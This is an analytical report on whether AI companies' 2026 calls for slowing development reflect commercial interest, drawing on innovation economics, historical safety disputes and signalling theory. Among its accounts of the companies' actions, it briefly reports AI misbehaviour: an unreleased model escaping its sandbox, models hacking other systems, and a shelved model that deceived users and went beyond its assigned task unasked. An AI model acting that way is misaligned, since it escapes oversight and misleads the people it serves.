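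## What incumbents and challengers did in earlier technology disputes

Earlier disputes give some idea of how companies behave when a safety rule would also make them money, though a foreseeable gain does not prove intent. In most of those disputes it is now fairly clear whether the danger was real, whereas people still argue about whether the dangers of AI are.

Since the 1960s, economists have studied whether the company in the lead has more reason than its challengers to develop the next technology. If it has less reason, it may welcome a rule that delays everyone.

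### What economic theory predicts

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what a cost-saving invention is worth to a monopolist and to an outside inventor. The monopolist gains only the difference between the new profit and the profit it already earned from the old method, while the outsider has no old profit to lose. Arrow concluded that a monopolist therefore has less incentive to invent. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

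Suppose an incumbent earns $100 million a year from its AI model, and a new model that made the old one worthless would earn $150 million. The incumbent would gain only $50 million a year by developing the new model, while a newcomer would gain $150 million. If the research cost the equivalent of $80 million a year, only the newcomer would develop it.

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped Arrow's assumption that nobody else could enter the monopolist's market. In their model, whichever company spends the most on research is certain to win a patent, so the race works like an auction. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature, Gilbert (2006) explains that the incumbent may bid more because winning would preserve its monopoly, while the newcomer would gain only a share of a competitive market.

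Suppose the new model is better but customers would still buy the old one. If the incumbent develops the new model, it earns $120 million a year from the two together. If the newcomer develops it, they compete, and the newcomer earns $50 million a year and the incumbent $40 million. The newcomer would therefore pay up to $50 million a year for the patent, while the incumbent would pay up to $80 million, the difference between $120 million and $40 million. So the incumbent innovates first and keeps the newcomer out.

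Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1983 that research spending makes a discovery more likely but cannot guarantee it. In a reply to Gilbert and Newbery the following year, *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984), she concluded that under this uncertainty an incumbent would invest less than a challenger and win the patent less than half the time. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until somebody makes the discovery, so speeding up the discovery would end that profit sooner.

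Suppose a research project has a 10 per cent chance this year of producing, ahead of anyone else, the model that would make the old one worthless. The project is worth $15 million to the newcomer, which is 10 per cent of $150 million. Its value to the incumbent depends on how likely a rival is to succeed otherwise. If no rival is close, success adds only $50 million to the incumbent's profit, so the project is worth $5 million. If a rival has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding otherwise, the incumbent can expect to keep only $10 million of its old profit. Success would then add $140 million, so the project is worth $14 million, almost as much as to the newcomer.

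Both patterns occur in real industries. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) studied hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established companies adopted new designs later than newcomers, despite having lower costs and strong reasons to keep newcomers out. Igami attributes more than half of the delay to their reluctance to compete with their own products. *Prices and Competition in Vertically Integrated Launch Markets* (2026) models the space industry. In the model, the leading company keeps newcomers out of satellite networks, as Gilbert and Newbery would predict, but a capable newcomer can still displace it in rocket launches.

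### Which theory fits the AI race

Arrow's result applies to a protected monopoly, which no AI company has. He treated a temporary monopoly open to new firms as closer to competition. Analysts at the R Street Institute cite research in which the technical lead passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that three developers each had more than 5 per cent of the revenue from paid AI models. It also estimates that a model that stayed the same while its rivals kept up with the frontier would lose more than nine-tenths of its market share within a year.

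Gilbert and Newbery's result holds only if the winner can exclude everyone else. A lead in AI doesn't give a company that right, because a rival can train an equally good model without infringing a patent on the first one. The result also requires that the incumbent can't make a deal with the winner. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if companies can sell patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. Gilbert and Newbery's argument would fit AI better if a single company could buy most of the advanced chips, since spending more would then shut others out.

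*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* discusses related models, which predict that even a tiny lead can make a rival give up when research involves no chance. AI companies that are behind have kept spending, which suggests they think they can still catch up.

Reinganum's model with a strong rival is probably the closest match. The incumbent would like to keep selling its current product, but it has to invest nearly as hard as its challengers because somebody will soon replace that product anyway, so it has a reason to want a freeze. In the example above, where the rival is 90 per cent likely to succeed, the incumbent can expect to earn $10 million this year without the research project and $24 million with it, before research costs. Under a freeze it would earn the full $100 million, which it could not get by stopping alone.

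*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that these older models all leave out danger. In an AI race, one company's research may expose every company to the same disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies share such a risk. They can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain. A leading company may therefore want a slowdown because of the danger, the profit or both, and we cannot tell which from theory alone.

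Challengers' incentives deserve the same scrutiny. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. A company may have a commercial reason to play up a danger when it leads and to play it down when it is catching up.

### Edison and alternating current

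Thomas Edison's company began supplying part of Manhattan with direct current in 1882. At its low voltage, so much power was lost in the wires that customers had to be within about a mile of the generator. George Westinghouse began selling alternating current in 1886. Transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it near the customer, so one station could serve a much larger area.

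Edison's company published a pamphlet in February 1888 warning that alternating current killed people. That summer an engineer named Harold Brown electrocuted dogs in front of an audience in New York, after preparing the experiments at Edison's laboratory. Brown also helped the state obtain Westinghouse generators for its new electric chair. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* published letters taken from Brown's office, which showed that he had been working with Edison's company. Edison nevertheless wrote in the *North American Review* that November: "My personal desire would be to prohibit entirely the use of alternating currents."

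Edison stood to gain a great deal from a ban on alternating current, the product of his main competitor, Westinghouse, but the danger was real. In October 1889 a current in the overhead wires killed a lineman, John Feeks, in front of a crowd in Manhattan. Alternating current at the frequencies power companies use also disturbs the heart more easily than an equal direct current. Edison seems to have believed at least some of what he said. In a private letter in 1886, before the public campaign, he predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size.

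High-voltage direct current, which many street lights used, could also kill people. Better insulation, buried cables and transformers that kept high voltage out of homes made alternating current safe enough for general use. Westinghouse was right that a ban was unnecessary, although he had as much reason to minimise the danger as Edison had to exaggerate it.

Edison never got his ban, and in 1892 his company merged with a competitor to form General Electric, which sold alternating current. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Hero and the Herd in Technological History* (1991) that Edison was mainly trying to delay the new system long enough to leave the business on good terms. If so, his campaign could have been worth the money even without a ban.

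### Two disputes over safety codes

Private organisations write many of the technical standards that governments later adopt as law. Companies send experts to the committees that draft these standards, because few other people know the equipment as well. In two cases that reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s, incumbents had used this process against a challenger.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers. ASME's codes are only advisory, but they have great economic influence, and many have become part of federal, state or local rules, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The boiler code required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell too low, because a boiler that runs dry can catch fire or explode.

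*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) describes a dispute that began when a new company, Hydrolevel, won a major customer from McDonnell & Miller, the leading manufacturer of boiler fuel cutoffs. Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so that bubbles and surges in the water would not shut down the boiler unnecessarily. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the boiler code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, an insurance executive. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that they had discussed over dinner how to get an answer from ASME that would help McDonnell & Miller against Hydrolevel.

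James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME, unaware that Hardin had helped write the letter, passed it to him. He drafted a reply saying that such devices gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. ASME sent the reply on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller showed it to customers as evidence that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

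ASME later issued a correction, explaining that a time delay was acceptable as long as the device still cut off the fuel before the water fell below the limit. Low water was a real danger, but the letter had given a misleading impression of Hydrolevel's product. Even after the correction, many customers continued to believe that the device violated the code. James revealed his part in the letter at a Senate hearing a few years later, and Hydrolevel sued but went bankrupt before the trial.

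McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000, while ASME fought the case, lost and had to pay $4.5 million. James and Hardin could shut Hydrolevel out without changing the code. They only had to influence how ASME interpreted it, which they could do by hiding their interest from the rest of the organisation.

The other dispute was about electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside a building. The National Fire Protection Association's electrical code allowed steel conduit, and the manufacturer Carlon, part of Indian Head, asked the association to allow its plastic tubing too. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that most American states had adopted the code line by line. A product the code left out was therefore very difficult to sell.

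In 1980, members of the National Fire Protection Association voted at their annual meeting on whether to allow plastic conduit for electrical wiring, which an expert panel had already approved. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how Allied, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic. The proposal lost by four votes, and the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* reports that Allied alone paid the dues and expenses of 155 people.

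The steel companies stood to lose sales to a cheaper and more flexible product, but their safety concern had some basis. Burning plastic conduit could give off toxic fumes, a particular worry in tall buildings. The jury found that Allied had acted partly out of a genuine belief that the plastic was unsafe and had not broken the association's rules. It still found that Allied had subverted the decision and unreasonably restrained trade, and it awarded Carlon $3.8 million in damages. The association allowed the plastic tubing in its code in 1984, at first only for buildings of up to three storeys.

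Allied had argued that it was immune from antitrust law, because American companies may lobby the government even for rules that hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court held that this immunity did not cover a vote inside a private association whose members had a financial interest in the result. The distinction could matter for AI companies. They are generally free to ask Congress for a law that burdens their rivals, but they have less protection if they write a standard among themselves and use it to exclude others.

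The two cases show that sincerity is not enough to make a process fair. James and Hardin concealed their role and misled customers. Allied's people may well have believed their own warning, but they replaced the judgement of the association's experts with a vote they had paid for. The government noted in its brief that giving a standards body accurate information about the dangers of a competitor's product would generally be lawful. Allied could have provided such information and left the decision to others.

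### DuPont and the phase-out of CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. They argued that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and break down there, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone.

DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, promised in advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it spent most of the next decade opposing restrictions. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont endorsed international limits the following year. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production by the end of the century. DuPont's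 chief executive still rejected a complete phase-out in early March 1988. Later that month, a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, and the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont had a commercial reason to start supporting limits on CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap product that many companies could make, whereas substitutes would be more expensive and few competitors had the resources to develop them. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a detailed history of the negotiations, Edward Parson doubted that a secret breakthrough in substitutes explained the company's decision. The scientific evidence had also become much stronger by then, so the timing fits either a commercial or a scientific motive.

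The replacement effect helps explain why DuPont might want a law even if it was ready to sell substitutes. As long as CFCs were legal, a new product would take sales from DuPont's old one, and customers could buy cheaper CFCs from other companies. A worldwide ban removed both problems. In the earlier example, the incumbent gained only $50 million from a new product because it gave up $100 million from the old one. If a law will end the old product anyway, the new one is worth the full $150 million.

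The danger was real, and the restrictions worked. CFC production has almost ended. According to a 2022 scientific assessment backed by the United Nations, the ozone layer should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

DuPont had money at stake on both sides of the dispute over CFCs at different times. Officials would have been wise to be sceptical in 1980, when the company said that the evidence was too weak for more restrictions. But dismissing the danger in 1988 because DuPont might profit from a ban would have been a serious mistake, since CFCs damaged the ozone layer regardless of the company's interests.

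### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States, supported the act, as did large health organisations. Philip Morris's main competitors opposed it and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's leading brand.

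The competitors had a point, because advertising restrictions make it harder for a smaller brand to win customers from a well-known one. The law also let companies keep selling cigarettes already on the market in February 2007 but required the FDA's permission for new ones. This worked much like a freeze on new products, which favours whoever is ahead when it begins.

In *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005), Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone examined Philip Morris's internal documents and concluded that the company wanted regulation partly to repair its reputation and improve its position in lawsuits. The tobacco industry had spent decades disputing the harm of smoking, partly through research it funded, and a company that accepted regulation could present itself as responsible. A critic who looked only at market share would miss this motive,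 which has little to do with competitors.

Philip Morris had not invented the danger, since smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21 per cent in 2009 to about 12 per cent in 2022, although it had been falling for decades before the 2009 law. Philip Morris's Marlboro brand still had more than 40 per cent of the market in 2022.

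Most health groups thought a law that might help Philip Morris was better than no law. The law also gave the FDA powers that could hurt the company badly, including the power to reduce the nicotine in cigarettes, which the agency proposed to use in January 2025. But the FDA may not ban all cigarettes or require that they contain no nicotine. Those two exceptions probably mattered more to Philip Morris's future than the general principle of regulation did.

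### When the supporters had little to gain

In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes could spread antibiotic resistance or cause cancer. The moratorium, which researchers appear to have observed, lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions.

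The signatories were delaying research in their own field. Berg had already postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from an animal tumour virus into bacteria. There was no biotechnology industry to protect, but some of the scientists had a commercial interest. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a central technique, which Stanford University applied to patent in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Still, a moratorium on using the technique was not an obvious way to make money from it.

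The disaster the scientists feared did not happen. The US government issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, and researchers have since done a huge number of such experiments without causing an epidemic. The scientists had good reason to be cautious when they knew so little, but their fears turned out to be wrong even though they had little to gain from a delay.

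European lawmakers wrote the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, to protect people's privacy, and the large American technology companies had not asked for it. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg measured how competition changed after the law took effect by tracking which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

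In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites' use of these suppliers for visitors from the EU fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Concentration is measured by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares, which gives extra weight to big companies. Two companies with equal shares would score 0.50, while an 80–20 split would score 0.68. Most of the increase in concentration came from the growing relative shares of suppliers owned by Google and Facebook.

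Google and Facebook therefore gained ground on smaller competitors from a law they had not sought. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the part of the market that regulators watched most closely. A safety rule for AI could likewise help large companies even if nobody with a commercial motive helped write it, so its drafters would need to check its effect on competition.

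### Comparing the cases

The table below groups the cases by whether the danger was real, based on current knowledge, and whether the people calling for restrictions stood to gain.

| | Proponent stood to gain | Proponent had little or nothing to gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger real, at least in part** | Edison and alternating current; Allied and plastic conduit; DuPont and CFCs from 1986; Philip Morris and tobacco | Molina and Rowland on CFCs; European lawmakers on data protection |
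| **Danger absent or misrepresented** | McDonnell & Miller and Hydrolevel's device | Scientists and recombinant DNA |

A danger can be real even when a company would profit from restricting it. CFCs are the clearest example, because people with no product to sell had identified the danger twelve years before DuPont supported international limits. McDonnell & Miller's campaign shows that a company can also use a false impression of danger to hurt a competitor. Knowing that a proponent would gain is therefore not enough to tell whether the danger is real.

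Some of the cases fit the table imperfectly, because a danger can be real without justifying the proposed restriction. Edison was right about the danger but wrong about the need for a ban. The steel companies had a reasonable concern about plastic conduit in tall buildings, but they kept it out of the code for small ones as well. Hydrolevel's device had to meet a genuine safety requirement, but it was misleading to claim that a time delay cast doubt on whether it could.

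The table also can't show how often such warnings are true. Four of the five proponents who stood to gain were warning of a danger that was at least partly real, but historians and lawyers remember these disputes because they were unusual. Two of them reached the Supreme Court only because the losing company sued, and Hydrolevel might never have learned the full story without James's testimony.

Famous cases can mislead people about how often self-interested warnings are false. Suppose 1,000 companies with something to gain have warned of a danger, and 900 were right. If one in a hundred of the true warnings and a quarter of the false ones become famous, people will remember nine true warnings and 25 false ones. They might conclude that about three-quarters of such warnings are false, when the real figure is 10 per cent. The bias could also run the other way, since the most successful deceptions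 may never come to light.

The table also leaves out companies that opposed safety measures, such as DuPont before 1986 and the American carmakers that agreed among themselves to hold back pollution controls. A fair history of commercial motives would include the dangers that companies denied as well as those they exaggerated.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which a new technology causes excitement and then fear, and the resulting laws protect incumbents. Some of the cases above, especially the tobacco law, support the worry about incumbents. But Edison's campaign produced no ban, and the restrictions on CFCs prevented serious harm even if DuPont profited from them. Examples of laws that did more harm than good can show that the pattern exists, but not how often new technologies follow it.

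The AI companies calling for a slowdown in 2026 are incumbents with respect to at least some of the rules they propose, but people still disagree about which earlier incumbent they most resemble. Like DuPont, they are asking for limits on their own most advanced products. Like Philip Morris, they could keep their lead because of some of those limits. A proposal to restrict only open-weight models would be closer to Edison's, because companies that sell closed models would be asking the government to stop a competing kind of product.

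Unlike James and Hardin, Amodei and Altman have made their main proposals publicly and under their own names. That lets others examine the proposals, but it does not settle who will interpret any resulting rules. If Congress required AI companies to pass an audit, a committee might have to decide whether a new safety method met the standard. An official reading the bill could ask who would sit on that committee, whether members would have to disclose their employers' interests, and whether a small company could appeal before it lost its customers.

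## Checking the companies' words against what they did

Amodei and Altman published their main proposals under their own names, but publishing a proposal is easy. A company that really feared its own technology would probably do things that cost it money, while one that only wanted to look responsible would avoid them. The four companies' actions are therefore a useful check on their calls for a slowdown, provided the observer can tell which actions are expensive.

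### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyzes how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more and wants something slightly different. The further apart their interests are, the less the listener learns.

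Suppose a danger lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and an official wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger deserves. An AI company knows the true level but would prefer a rule 10 points stricter. The official can't rely on an exact figure from the company, because the company would add 10 points to it. But the company can credibly say whether the danger is below or above 30. The official would then set the rule at the middle of that range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". If the danger is 20, the company wants a rule of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "below". If the danger is 40, the company wants a rule of 50, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully says "above".

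A company that wanted a rule at least 25 points too strict would give the stronger warning every time, so the official would learn nothing from it. With the smaller bias, the official learns more from the company's reassurance than from its warning, because "below 30" rules out most of the scale and "above 30" rules out less than a third of it. If a company would profit from looser rules, the official learns more from its warnings.

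A listener can learn more from a speaker's actions than from their words. Michael Spence explained why in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with the example of education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people usually find it easier to get a degree. A degree can therefore help employers choose even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people would find it too much trouble for the extra pay. Similarly, a costly signal is an action that a sincere speaker would take but an insincere one would not, because they would lose more than they gained.

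Suppose delaying a model would cost any company $800 million in sales but earn it trust from officials, customers and recruits worth $500 million. An insincere company would lose $300 million, so it would not delay. A sincere company might also value the extra safety at $400 million, so it would consider itself $100 million better off and would delay. If the trust were worth $1 billion, both companies would delay, and an observer could not tell which was sincere.

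The same delay is therefore weaker evidence when the reward for looking responsible is high. That reward was probably very high in the autumn of 2026, when Congress was considering new laws and both Anthropic and OpenAI were raising money from investors. Even a perfect signal would show only that the speaker was sincere, not that the danger was real. The scientists who postponed their own DNA experiments in 1974 gave up a fair amount by waiting, and the disaster they feared never came.

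### Ranking the actions by cost

The table below lists what a company can do to support its words, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Action | Cost to an insincere company | Who had done it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Essay or social media post | Almost nothing | Leaders of all four companies |
| Voluntary accord | Some staff and auditors' fees | All four companies |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Risk that they find and publish something damaging | Anthropic had begun; OpenAI had promised |
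| Delayed release | Lost sales | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Delayed training run | Lost ground that may carry over to later models | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Support for a binding law | Depends on the law's chance of passing | Varies from bill to bill |

The order is only approximate. A delay of a few days could cost much less than an evaluator who discovered a scandal.

Supporting a law can be more expensive for a company than other actions, because the company can't withdraw from a law when it becomes inconvenient. The expected cost of an endorsement also depends on how much it raises the law's chance of passing. If a law would cost a company $1 billion and its endorsement raises that chance from 5 to 7 per cent, the expected cost of the endorsement is $20 million. If the endorsement raises the chance from 45 to 60 per cent, the expected cost is $150 million. Support for a bill that is close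 to a vote is therefore better evidence that a company means what it says than an outline of a future law.

### Anthropic's evaluators and its six-week delay

Anthropic has acted at every level of the table. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and has let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

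METR published this finding a few weeks before Amodei's second essay, and it was awkward for a company asking everyone to slow down. Anthropic took a real risk by letting outsiders look. But the finding also supported Amodei's argument that AI was speeding up, so it was less damaging than evidence of a hidden accident would have been.

Anthropic gives up more by delaying training. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in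 new essay*). If Anthropic were three months ahead and its rivals kept working, it would lose almost half of its lead.

The pause may have set Anthropic back less than it seems. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader called Archimedes asked whether it was "safety-washing". Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. A third, RogerDearnaley, noted in Anthropic's favor that it was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. But he added that OpenAI had slowed down by about as much that autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic gave up much less of its lead than it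 would have by stopping alone.

Outsiders can't answer Archimedes' question, because Anthropic didn't publish a start date for the training run before postponing it. The embedded evaluators could if they can see the original schedule and how the company used its computers during the six weeks.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. The rise doesn't prove that the delay was good for business, but if investors liked the delay, an insincere company would also have had a reason to delay. Amodei's "race to the top" raises a similar problem, because the more recruits and customers reward caution, the less we can learn about a company's motives from its cautious acts.

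Karpf's complaint that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone going public still stands. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later. Announcing it before the sale would have been a stronger signal of concern, because unhappy investors could have paid less for the shares. The company also released new Claude models that month.

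A sincere company might also want $81 billion, since safety research and secure data centres are expensive. But shareholders who have just paid that much will expect growth, and Anthropic may find long delays harder to defend than it did as a private company. Its status as a public benefit corporation gives it some protection, because directors can weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning may not show that the company is sincere, even though it could deter investors. American companies can face lawsuits if they leave a serious risk out of a prospectus, so an insincere company might have included the same warning.

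### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI slowed down before Amodei wrote his first essay. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that on 18 August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules.

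The pause did not stop new products for long. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes this as "breakneck speed". The launches show that OpenAI kept earning money from its latest work while it paused. The pause could still have been real, because a company can pause training and release models it has already trained.

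Altman then raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that OpenAI was short of computing power. So many people were using Astra that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A joint pause in training could have freed chips for paying customers without letting a rival get ahead. The shortage came after Astra's launch, so it can't explain the August pause, but it meant OpenAI would have given up less by pausing in September.

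On 16 September, Eric Hal Schwartz complained in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that no leader calling for restraint had said which model would be delayed because of it. OpenAI gave an answer twelve days later, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking with the user.

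This is better evidence than a delay to an unscheduled model, because journalists knew about the October plan. But a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might also have shelved a model that deceives its users and does things they didn't ask for, to avoid angry customers and lawsuits. The gap was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A cleaner test would be whether a company withholds a model that is safe for customers but dangerous to the public, such as one unusually good at helping people make biological weapons, because it would be giving up sales it could otherwise expect to make.

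OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing. According to Basu, Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", which sounds more cautious than Anthropic's course. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, valuing the company at about $1.4 trillion. The postponement disappointed employees and early investors who wanted to sell their shares, but the company could still raise money.

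The most damaging evidence about OpenAI comes from the *New York Times*. As Basu notes, the newspaper reported on 29 September that executives had dismissed safety concerns raised by people inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other systems. Companies expect praise for the restraint they announce, but they make most internal decisions without an audience, so how executives treated a warning they never expected anyone else to read is a good guide to how seriously they took the risk at the time. It is less reliable as a guide to what they believed after the hacking had frightened them.

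Later that autumn, OpenAI described its current precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* and said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. If the company published its planned release dates in advance, a reader could test that claim by comparing them with the actual dates for the next few models.

### Google and SpaceXAI

Google and SpaceXAI have fewer actions to point to. Their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay in September, and both companies signed the White House accord. When Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, Google DeepMind offered only another endorsement. VandeHei and Allen report that Hassabis backed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

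Both companies had made firmer promises before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, xAI and more than a dozen other companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, explain how they tested their models, and hold back any model whose severe risks they could not reduce enough. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report and published a short one weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for completing its safety framework and released Grok 4 that July, more than a month before it published a safety report.

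Publishing a report on time is much easier than delaying a model, so a company that misses a reporting deadline gives outsiders some reason to doubt that it would keep a promise to delay one. Neither case shows that the models were unsafe, and both companies eventually published their reports.

Fortune reported in October that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. Much of that money goes on data centres and chips, which can serve customers and run safety research as well as train new models. A company can therefore spend heavily and still want frontier development to slow. But the plan suggests that Alphabet did not expect a strict slowdown soon, and the spending gives it a reason to resist one, because idle data centres lose money.

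### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks other systems
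- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no limit on the pace of AI development, so a company could follow it completely and still train its next model as fast as before. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks, who had dared the companies to slow down voluntarily, said they were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. By then, only OpenAI had announced a pause.

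The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, adds that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

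The deadlines make the accord easier to check. In January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative because hiring one costs so little. Keeping the promise would prove much less. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company can hire an auditor long before it has to act on bad news. An auditor chosen and paid by the company may also not be independent.

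### What happened to older promises

Companies can easily make promises that are tested only later, when keeping them would hurt the business. A company's record on earlier promises is therefore better evidence than the wording of its new ones.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that this might apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In December 2026 OpenAI was still competing hard with Anthropic, which was founded mostly by former OpenAI employees and was arguably the kind of project the charter described.

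That doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word. The company never said who would decide whether a rival shared its values, or how to estimate the rival's chances. OpenAI can always say that the condition has not been met, so it has never had to give anything up because of the clause.

In July 2023 OpenAI made a more specific promise, which outsiders could check. It said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders had left, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to the promised share.

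Anthropic's main promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be, and promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. This looked like a serious commitment, because pausing alone would be very expensive for a leading company.

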